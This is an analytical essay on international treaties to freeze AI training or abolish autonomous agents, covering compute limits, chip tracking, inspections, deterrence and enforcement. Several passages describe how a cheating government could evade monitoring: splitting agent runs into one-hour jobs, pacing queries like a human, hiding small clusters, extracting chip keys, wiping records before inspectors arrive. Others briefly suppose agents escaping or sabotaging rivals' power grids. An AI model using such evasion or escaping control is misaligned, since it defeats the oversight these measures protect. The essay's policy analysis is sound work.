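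Developers who train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show inspectors their code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. As with the general-purpose criterion, anything not expressly permitted would be illegal, so a developer couldn't escape the rule by inventing a new method. The treaty's technical body could, as an exception, authorise training for self-driving cars, medical technology and similar uses, even above 10^24 FLOP.

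The draft also restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or cut the compute it needs
- ways of training AI outside monitored facilities, for instance by spreading the work over many small sites
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would classify each project as controlled or prohibited. They would monitor controlled projects, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues draw partly on the precedent of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private person comes up with it. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. That boundary looks hard to police, because a technique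 that lets a diagnostic model learn from half as many scans might also let a general model learn from half as much text.

The programmer could go on using her model in all three ways, because it is older than the treaty. The draft forbids anyone to deploy a superintelligence, but the presumption about aims applies only to development, so a model that people already use isn't presumed to be a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. In August 2025, they didn't think it was obvious that existing AIs could do much to bring superintelligence closer.

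The freeze restricts agents only loosely, because its limits don't cover prompting or the program that surrounds the model. The programmer could write a better program that kept the model working for a week instead of a day without breaking any rule. She could also do some extra training to make the model a better agent, and she would need no approval until the training reached 10^22 FLOP. That would take about a week on 16 H100s, the largest cluster a hospital could keep without declaring it.

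### Whether any draft abolishes agents

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) goes further than MIRI. The draft also sets its main limit at 10^24 FLOP, but it bans the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above that limit, by both civilians and armed forces. Owners of larger models would have to stop using them and get rid of them. The draft separately bans developing or using human-level AI, which it defines as AI that performs as well as people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would stay legal if their developers and users followed safety rules.

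Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers often train with shorter numbers, which are faster to process. A company could therefore argue that it had performed hardly any FLOP. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

The table applies each rule to the hospital. It assumes that the developer trained the model in 2025 with 4×10^24 FLOP.

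| Rule | Morning question | Supervised edits | Overnight run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peaceful purposes only | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Cohen and colleagues | Illegal if the model is a capable long-term planner | Same | Same |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
| Aguirre | Legal | Probably legal | Illegal if the model is general and intelligent enough |
| Rules of conduct | Legal | Legal | Legal while the agent keeps the rules |
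| Scher and colleagues | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Miotti | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

Miotti's rule would remove both the hospital's question-answering service and its agent. But if a developer produced an equally good model with slightly less than 10^24 FLOP, the overnight run could be legal again, subject to the safety rules and the ban on human-level AI. His draft would abolish large models, whether or not they are used as agents. Mitchell and colleagues and Aguirre distinguish the overnight run from answering a question, but neither work is a draft treaty. No published treaty text seems to abolish autonomous agents as such.

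The simplest clause banning agents would forbid letting an AI system act for more than a fixed time, say an hour, without a person's approval. A programmer who wanted an AI system to move a database overnight could get around it by splitting the work into one-hour jobs, each of which leaves notes for the next. Each job would look like a service, but together they would move the database just as an agent would. The clause would therefore have to treat jobs as one run if they serve the same goal, so inspectors would still have to judge goals. It would also ban thermostats and self-driving cars, which act for long periods without approval, unless it applied only to general-purpose models. A workable clause would probably need a time limit, a test of generality and a minimum level of ability. Training compute is the obvious candidate for setting that minimum, because both sides can write it into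 a treaty as a number.

### How a compute limit erodes

A fixed training limit of 10^24 FLOP allows more capable models as training methods improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years the limit allows a model that would have taken 10^24 × r^t FLOP at the start. At the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues use, that is 2.7×10^25 FLOP after three years.

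A more recent estimate is twice as fast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They assume that a model's score C depends on its training compute F through the equation C = k log F + b, where k measures how much the score rises with compute and b measures the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in the same generation share training methods. k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

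At sixfold, 10^24 FLOP would do after three years what 2.2×10^26 did at the start. Officials could instead keep lowering the limit so that it always allowed the same level of ability, as Miotti intends with his yearly reviews. But they would soon be trying to regulate very small amounts of compute:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Limit needed to allow no more than at the start | Time to reach that limit on 16 H100s |
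| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| Threefold | 2.7×10^25 | 3.7×10^22 | 27 days |
| Sixfold | 2.2×10^26 | 4.6×10^21 | 3.4 days |

The last column uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about how fast the chips work in practice. In the sixfold case, a cluster small enough to escape the draft's reporting rules could break the new limit in less than a week. Officials would also have to monitor much smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

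The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave such different results that Ho and colleagues put the range at no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Their method also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which they didn't have enough data to check. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If that pattern is common, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would erode more slowly than figures from the largest models suggest. However, researchers who weren't allowed to exceed that limit would presumably look for methods that work well on smaller runs.

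Under a freeze, a developer could also use an existing large model to generate training data for a small one. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way because the small model benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total. The compute saved would add to the sixfold gain, unless inspectors kept the technique off the approved list.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A treaty body that revised its limit once a year could fall far behind after a discovery like that.

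Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 suggest that 10^24 FLOP is closer to the frontier than it had seemed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. Many took considerably less. If better methods reduced the compute needed threefold a year, they would close this 100-fold gap in 4.2 years, or in 2.6 years at sixfold a year, but the halt might have to last for decades.

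backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He guesses that matching an early version of Fable would still take about 10^26 FLOP even with the better methods of 2026. So a developer who obeyed the 10^24 limit probably couldn't train such a model today. But the margin depends on holding back research.

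Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about domestic law. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models, and that Anthropic has since June recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, not only the size of a training run.

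Pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, is a measure closer to ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit wouldn't weaken as pretraining became more efficient, because a better method would lower the loss. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. This is a serious gap for a ban on agents, because a developer could take a model that met the loss limit and train it to work alone for a week instead of a day without changing its pretraining loss.

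## Detecting a violation before it succeeds

Suppose most of the world has agreed on what a forbidden agent is and has signed a treaty. A government that decides to cheat still needs time to acquire what the treaty bans. This is its breakout time, which runs from the first illegal step to the point where nobody can undo the result. Other governments need time to notice the violation and more time to do something about it. The ban protects them only if

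detection time + response time < breakout time.

How long breakout takes depends mostly on what the cheater already has.

### Months or hours

A government without a large data centre has to build one before it can train a forbidden model. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. Suppose work begins on 1 January and a satellite photographs suspicious cooling equipment on 1 March. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the suspected government has five days to explain, and must open the site within 24 hours once the Executive Council calls for an inspection. Even if the council argues for a week, inspectors arrive by the middle of March. Other governments then have about six weeks to act before a data centre built in four months is ready, or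 more than nine months on the 12-month schedule, plus however long the training takes.

Now suppose the government already has 10,000 chips in a declared data centre, running a model that answers the public's questions while inspectors watch. The government expels the inspectors and starts a program that turns the model into thousands of agents. It doesn't need to build or train anything, so the agents are working within hours. The expulsion is obvious at once, but foreign governments will probably need days to agree on a response. If the government instead starts the agents secretly and leaves the inspectors in place, detection could take weeks or never happen.

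A freeze on training therefore gives the defenders months in many cases, while abolition may give them only hours. This is the biggest practical difference between the two kinds of ban.

A treaty can lengthen breakout time by removing AI chips and the supply chain that makes them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild both, but they decided against this because the chips also run useful services. A treaty could instead shorten the time needed to respond. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently shut the chips off, although a switch that could stop a cheater within an hour would also let a rival shut down a compliant country's chips that quickly. Alternatively, chips could need regular licences from several governments to keep working. If each licence lasted a week, a government that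 expelled its inspectors would have at most a week of computing left. Scher and colleagues mention both ideas but include neither in their draft's withdrawal terms.

### Finding the chips

Under the draft, each party has 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and to submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. It also can't scrap a broken chip without oversight, since a chip reported as broken could be working in a secret data centre.

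New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three firms make nearly all the special memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China is developing its own supply chain, so the inspectors would have to work there too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

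Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten start from data by Epoch AI, a research group, on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, but that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred secret data centres of 10,000 chips each.

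Whether anyone could see such a data centre from outside depends on its size. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each site and the time it would need for a training run, based on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an observer might notice | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 12 days |
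| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, odd for so small a building | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 32 years |

A cheater who wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP within a year needs thousands of chips and runs a serious risk of being detected. But exceeding the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes only four months with hardware that fits in a shipping container. Electricity bills don't help much in finding a site that small, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

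The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is limited. It comes from a single program, by Joshua Clymer, that searches satellite pictures for data centres. In his sample, it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. But those data centres weren't hidden on purpose, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government tried to conceal a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, nobody could rule out that it had succeeded.

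Chips could also report where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists a method that measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Frankfurt within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Frankfurt. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem further away, but not nearer. The method is new, but much less invasive than the established one of sending inspectors to count the chips.

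The weak point in tracking a chip's location is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. They still prefer tracking chips to searching for the buildings that house them, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites.

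### Telling an agent from a chatbot

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Training a model is relatively easy to distinguish from running one. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large sets of corrections to the model's weights. When a model answers questions, the group of chips running it has to send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an outside link that can carry text but is too slow for the corrections. Inspectors would have to check the cables, but they wouldn't need to see anyone's code or data. Existing technology would probably need only small changes.

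This is one of the best ideas for verifying a freeze, but it doesn't help verify abolition, because an agent, like a chatbot, works by reading and writing text. When the hospital's agent moves a database overnight, its commands and their results fit easily through the slow link. The program that sends the results back can run on an ordinary laptop in another building. Power meters don't help either, because the chips do the same kind of work for an agent as for a chatbot.

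Inspectors would therefore need to know what the text says. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually give evidence of compliance by itself:

- security features inside the chips, which keep a record of what each chip does
- taps on the network, which copy the data that passes between chips
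- sensors for things like power use, combined with checks on the owner's records
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Inspectors use the sensors together with a declaration from the data centre's owner of which jobs its chips ran. They repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. They also estimate from the power readings how much work the chips did in total. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of it, the chips had little time left for anything secret.

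Accounting for "nearly all" chips is good enough to catch a large training run. If the accounts for 10,000 chips are off by 1%, the equivalent of 100 chips could be doing undeclared work, and according to the table, 100 chips would take 32 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But 100 chips are plenty for running agents. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and running a small group of agents falls well below that scale.

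The text would sometimes reveal an agent, because a long series of commands and error messages at three in the morning doesn't look like a person chatting. However, a cheater could split the work into separate questions and send them at a human pace. A rule that allows supervised agents is even harder to verify, because from the data centre a click by the supervising programmer looks the same as a click by a program imitating her.

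| Method | Large training run | Agent or chatbot? | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite pictures, power records | Can find a large site | Can't tell | In use |
| Chip registers, factory monitoring | Limit who has enough chips | Can't tell | Possible now, given access |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Prevent it | Can't tell | Small changes to existing equipment |
| Power sensors and repeated jobs | Could detect it | Sometimes, if the records include the text | Needs more research and trusted computers |
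| Network taps, records on the chip | Could detect it | Sometimes, from the text | Needs more research |
| Whistleblowers, interviews | If somebody talks | If somebody talks | Ready |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. A year later, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expected that cheaters could get around the devices on and near the chips until there was substantial progress. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop secure remote monitoring of chips, plus the time needed to make new chips or refit old ones. Until then, the safe choices are to keep inspectors in the building or to turn the chips off.

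Reading the text would also intrude on a great many people, because a monitor looking for hidden agents would have to go through what the public asks its chatbots, including medical questions and company secrets. AI companies already scan conversations for some purposes, such as catching users who want to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues aren't sure how comprehensive this is. Baker and colleagues want confidential analysis, in which a machine checks the data and reports to inspectors only whether it found a violation. The machine would need a definition of an agent that it could apply without human judgement.

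All of this assumes that the model stays where inspectors can watch it. Scher and Thiergart suggest guarding a model's weights so well that they never leave the data centre, but it is too late to do that for many models. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train, five times the draft's limit. Its roughly 120 billion weights fill 240 gigabytes at two bytes each. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep undeclared have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for five copies, and each copy can work on several tasks at once. Inspectors could therefore never honestly certify that nobody in a country is running an agent, though they might be able to certify that nobody is running a hundred thousand of them.

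### People who talk

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The MIRI draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, cancels contracts that would keep them quiet, and offers asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but noted that governments may see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a forbidden project when more people know about it. Suppose each person in the project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. With ten people, it is about 10%. Training a frontier model in secret would probably take hundreds of engineers, chip suppliers and builders, but a team of ten could run agents on an existing model.

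Even the larger figure is optimistic for a dictatorship. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and had run for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. People who fear for their families, or who believe the other side is cheating too, have a yearly chance of talking far below 1%.

Research restrictions depend even more on people, because a new training method can begin as an idea in someone's head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check that researchers obey a ban, ranked by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. Some are aimed at secret projects and others at known laboratories or declared chips. Nobody has yet tried the methods against a government determined to hide something.

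### Challenge inspections

When intelligence or a whistleblower points to a suspicious building, inspectors need to get inside. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request an inspection of any place in another party's territory, with at least 12 hours' notice to the host before the team reaches the border. The treaty's council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Malta could therefore have a factory in Russia inspected over Russia's objections, at least on paper. The inspectors might not see everything, since the host may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

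No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. It is hard to say why nobody has, but a government that makes a request publicly accuses another, looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may have to reveal how it learned about the site. The right to inspect may still have deterred some violations, but there is no way to count those.

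The MIRI draft keeps the procedure's name but reverses the default. An inspection goes ahead only if every member of the Executive Council approves, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own territory. The accused party must also approve the inspectors.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is otherwise strict, but it has a serious weakness, which is that China could refuse a challenge inspection. The two powers would watch each other with satellites, spies and intercepted signals, and the treaty's staff would have to give both of them everything they learned. Inspectors would also be permanently present at declared data centres. But challenge inspections are meant for suspicious buildings that aren't on the register, and there the United States would depend on its own spies and on China's goodwill. A refusal would give the Americans some evidence, but it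 wouldn't prove that China was hiding chips, because China might be protecting an unrelated military secret.

The draft also caps inspections at 20 a year in each party's territory, a limit the council can change. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, the power used by 100 H100s. If a fifth of them were in one country, 20 inspections would cover between 0.3% and 1% of its sites in a year, so inspectors would need good tips about where to look.

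Twenty-four hours is fast for a treaty, but the owner can stop the agents in seconds, wipe the records and load a chatbot. Officials may watch the site during those 24 hours and search people and vehicles as they leave, so the chips will probably still be there when the inspectors arrive, but the agents may be gone. A chemical plant is much harder to clean because traces of nerve agent can remain in the pipes.

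### When cheating pays

A government that thinks about cheating has to weigh the chance of getting caught. Let p be the probability that others detect the violation in time to stop it, G the gain if they don't, and L the penalty if they do. Compliance counts as zero. Cheating is then worth (1−p)G − pL on average, so it does not pay if

(1−p)G < pL.

Equivalently, p must be greater than G/(G+L). If the gain and the penalty are equally large, a detection rate just above 50% is enough. If the gain is ten times the penalty, inspectors need 91%. At a hundred times, they need 99%, and it's hard to imagine any of the methods above reaching that against a great power.

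Breakout time affects p, because a quicker violation gives inspectors less time to find it. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of discovering a secret project in each year it runs. This figure is invented, but others would produce a similar pattern.

| Time the cheater needs | Chance of detection in time | Penalty needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 66% | 0.5 × gain |
| 1 year | 30% | 2.3 × gain |
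| 4 months | 11% | 7.9 × gain |
| 1 week | 0.7% | 145 × gain |

Inspectors who give reasonable protection against a three-year project are almost useless against a one-week project. Late discovery also weakens deterrence more than the table suggests, because a cheater caught only after it has succeeded suffers the penalty but keeps the gain. When every detection is late, cheating is unprofitable only if G < pL, so even certain detection fails to deter unless the penalty is larger than the gain.

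AI differs from nerve gas because its G is very large. By 1991 the United States had little to gain from chemical weapons, so modest penalties and imperfect inspections were enough. A leader who believes that large numbers of AI agents would give his country lasting control over its rivals may see no penalty short of war as comparable. Raising L further might not help, because other governments have to be willing to carry out the threat.

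Scher and colleagues think that the gain from cheating is illusory, because whoever built a superintelligence today would die along with everyone else. If leaders believe this, G is negative and p hardly matters. The argument is good for superintelligence but weaker for agents. A few thousand agents that write software and break into foreign networks would be useful to a government, and the chance that they escape may look small to officials who are used to running risks. But these officials would gain less than world domination, which makes them easier to deter. A ban on agents has to deter people who expect a moderate advantage at moderate risk, and there are probably more of them than people who would risk building a superintelligence.

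The formula also leaves out the risk of complying. A government that suspects its rival of cheating sees a risk that it is falling behind by obeying the ban. Each side's suspicion then gives the other more reason to cheat, even if neither has cheated.

### Schelling's nervous world

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought that abolishing nuclear weapons would create this kind of fear. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) pointed out that states would still be able to make bombs after dismantling the ones they had. He had written about India in 1976 that the useful question is how many weapons a country could produce and how quickly. He compared this capacity to that of Switzerland, which didn't really have an army but could raise one within a day of deciding to.

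He also doubted that inspectors could find everything. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, and he believed that only fear of a whistleblower would make hiding it risky. A responsible government would therefore keep some and assume that others were doing the same.

In a crisis between two disarmed powers, each would expect the other to rebuild, so each would hurry to rebuild first. The winner might use its first few bombs to destroy the loser's laboratories, or threaten to do so unless the loser surrendered. Both would know this beforehand and keep their teams on constant alert. "It would be a nervous world," Schelling concluded, and he preferred the existing one, in which nuclear powers had spent decades making their forces hard to destroy in a surprise attack.

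Jonathan Schell had offered an answer 25 years earlier in *The Abolition*. A reader's letter to The New York Review of Books summarised it as the idea that nuclear weapons can deter without existing. If both sides can rebuild, neither gains much by going first, because the other will soon have bombs too. In the 1990s Michael Mazarr, an American defence analyst, developed a related proposal for "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which states would take their weapons apart but keep the parts and the skills to reassemble them. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) reviews this line of thought and the objections to it, and concludes that the approach might at least help states reduce their arsenals, even if it can't make complete abolition safe.

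The disagreement is mainly about what happens when one side is slower to rebuild. Ford argues in New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* that a country that expects to lose the race has a reason to start it early, and that the country in front has a reason to strike before its rival catches up. Schell's argument works best if both sides can rebuild at about the same speed and neither can destroy the other's ability to rebuild. Bollfrass (2009) adds in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that few states could hide bomb material, and that countries able to agree on disarmament would presumably have better relations than the ones in Schelling's crisis. This seems right, but relations can get worse after a treaty enters into force.

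Software changes both sides of this argument. A stored model is easier to hide than plutonium because it fits on a cheap drive and gives off no radiation. Its owner can also keep copies in a hundred places, so no surprise attack could destroy them all. This supports Schell's argument, since each side would know that the other could always start again.

AI models need chips, and large groups of chips are easy to hit. Schelling worried about plans to store warheads centrally under inspection, because inspection would reveal where they were and central storage would give an enemy fewer targets to destroy. The MIRI draft treaty would put chips in declared sites, partly so that others could disable them if necessary. That makes cheating riskier for the cheater, but it also means that in a crisis each side knows where nearly all of the other's chips are, and the one that strikes first may be the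 only one left with many. Spreading the chips over more sites could reduce this danger, but inspectors would have more places to watch.

The speed of rebuilding matters too. Two countries with similar chips and the same stored models could both have agents running within hours, so the second to start would be only slightly behind. If a day's lead is worth little, Schell is right and the shared ability to start agents deters both. If the first agents can use that day to break into the rival's data centres, the lead may be decisive, and Schelling's nervous officials would keep their agents ready to start immediately. Nobody knows which is closer to right. The answer probably depends on how good the models are when the ban begins, which is a reason to combine abolition with a freeze and to start both early.

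Deterrence also requires a target that the threat can punish. If a cheater's agent escapes, threatening to start more agents in return doesn't punish that agent, and the new agents could escape too.

### Leaving openly

A government that finds the ban intolerable may not need to cheat, because most arms treaties let a party leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and a statement that extraordinary events have put the country's supreme interests at risk. Finke surveyed earlier treaties and found that they mainly regulate how an unhappy state may leave and don't specify conditions under which the whole treaty ends.

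For AI he recommends four months' notice before withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly gets enough chips to catch up with the leaders and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest such construction took four months, so the parties could leave in time to stay ahead. That notice period would be short for a treaty, since only 28% of a set of 86 agreements had one as short or shorter.

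The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, for nearly the opposite reason. Its drafters worry more about a state that leaves the treaty than about a country outside it. During those 12 months the departing state must send its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines abroad, to places the council approves, or make them permanently useless. The remaining parties can still act against it afterwards if it pursues superintelligence. But it's hard to picture the United States or China shipping its data centres abroad after deciding that its survival was at stake. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build in practice. North Korea, for example, left the NPT and accepted years of sanctions to keep its nuclear weapons.

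Neither notice period offers much protection against stored models. A state could keep a copy of the weights, give notice correctly, hand over most of its chips and still be able to run many agents on the day it leaves. Notice gives the other states time to prepare, provided the departing state doesn't start running agents before the notice period ends.

States can also leave a treaty because of a threat unrelated to cheating by a party. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Their governments wanted to be able to mine the frontier if Russia attacked. They gave the required six months' notice and were out by February 2026. Under the treaty, a state at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is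 over. Ukraine, already at war, declared that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

The mine ban had worked reasonably well among its members for 25 years. These five left because they came to believe they needed the banned weapon against a country that still had it. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. South Korea has remained in the Chemical Weapons Convention despite North Korea's suspected stockpile, and it can respond to a gas attack with other weapons and American help. Parties to a ban on agents would face the same choice if one capable country stayed outside. Those that thought they could defend themselves without agents might stay, and the rest could lawfully withdraw.

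## Enforcing the ban without the banned systems

A government caught running banned agents may carry on, and under a universal ban the other parties must then stop it without agents of their own. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention also have to enforce a ban without the banned weapons. Under Article XII, they can suspend a violator's rights, recommend sanctions and refer grave cases to the UN Security Council. Some governments have gone beyond the treaty and used conventional missiles. Syria has tested this kind of enforcement more than any other country. Enforcers don't need the banned weapon for any of these measures, at least when it is a chemical weapon.

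### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Syria had a large chemical arsenal and had never joined the CWC. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes with cruise missiles. The United States still had some chemical weapons awaiting destruction, but they played no part in the threat. Obama's position was weak because the British Parliament had voted against taking part and Congress looked likely to reject the strikes too. Before Congress could vote, Russia, Syria's main ally, proposed that Syria give up its arsenal.

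On 14 September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on terms, and Syria applied to join the treaty. Two weeks later the OPCW's council ordered inspections from 1 October and the elimination of the whole arsenal by mid-2014 (OPCW-UN Joint Mission, *OPCW Executive Council adopts historic decision on destruction of Syria chemical weapons*, 2013). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014, and the crew of an American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. The removal took place during a civil war, and the United States did not launch missiles to force it.

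But the declaration was incomplete. Syria listed 26 sites, while the OPCW believed there were about 100 more (Taha (2026), *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Inspectors found part of the undeclared arsenal only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them search. The munitions they found in May 2026 had been hidden for more than twelve years and included rockets of the type that hit Ghouta (UN Geneva (2026)). Even then, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" (UN News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)).

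Syria also kept using gas. On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it said the attack had been launched. A year later, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, and the United States, Britain and France struck three sites they linked to the chemical programme. Syria and Russia denied that Syrian forces had carried out either attack. No attack as deadly as Douma followed, but this is weak evidence that the strikes worked, because Assad was winning the war by then and had less use for gas. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*, the new government's envoy says the last documented chemical attack was on 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fell.

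The Security Council did little. In 2013 it had resolved to impose measures if Syria broke its promises, but doing so required another vote, which Russia could veto. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. That November, Russia ended a joint UN-OPCW investigation by vetoing its renewal, a few weeks after the investigators had blamed Syria for the attack on Khan Shaykhun.

No state has a veto in the OPCW. In 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify attackers. In 2021, Asharq Al-Awsat reported, they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, with Russia and China against. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic. The suspension came four years after the attacks that prompted it, and Assad stayed in power for more than three years afterwards.

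The missile strikes were faster but legally doubtful. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the attackers had neither justification. Britain argued that a state may use limited force to relieve extreme humanitarian suffering, a doctrine that few other governments accept. The United States cited its interest in deterring the use of chemical weapons. Russia called the 2018 strikes aggression, but only China and Bolivia joined it in voting for its resolution condemning them. Much of the Council seems to have been willing to tolerate strikes it could not authorise.

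Syria shows that conventional threats can remove a large part of a banned arsenal, but not that they can remove all of it or stop a determined government from using the rest. It was also an easy case because Syria was weak. When Britain blamed Russia for the poisoning in Salisbury, more than 20 countries together expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, but nobody proposed bombing a Russian laboratory.

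The other reason a ban on chemical weapons can be enforced without them is that sarin can't stop a cruise missile. An enforcer can do without a banned weapon only if the violator can't use that weapon to defeat the enforcement. Nuclear weapons fail this test, because bombing North Korea became far more dangerous once it had the bomb. With AI agents, the result depends on how many the violator has and how capable they are. A government with fifty agents could hardly stop an air raid, but one with a million capable agents might read the enforcers' plans beforehand or shut down their power grids in retaliation. Enforcers without agents therefore have to act while the violation is still small.

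### States, companies and loose agents

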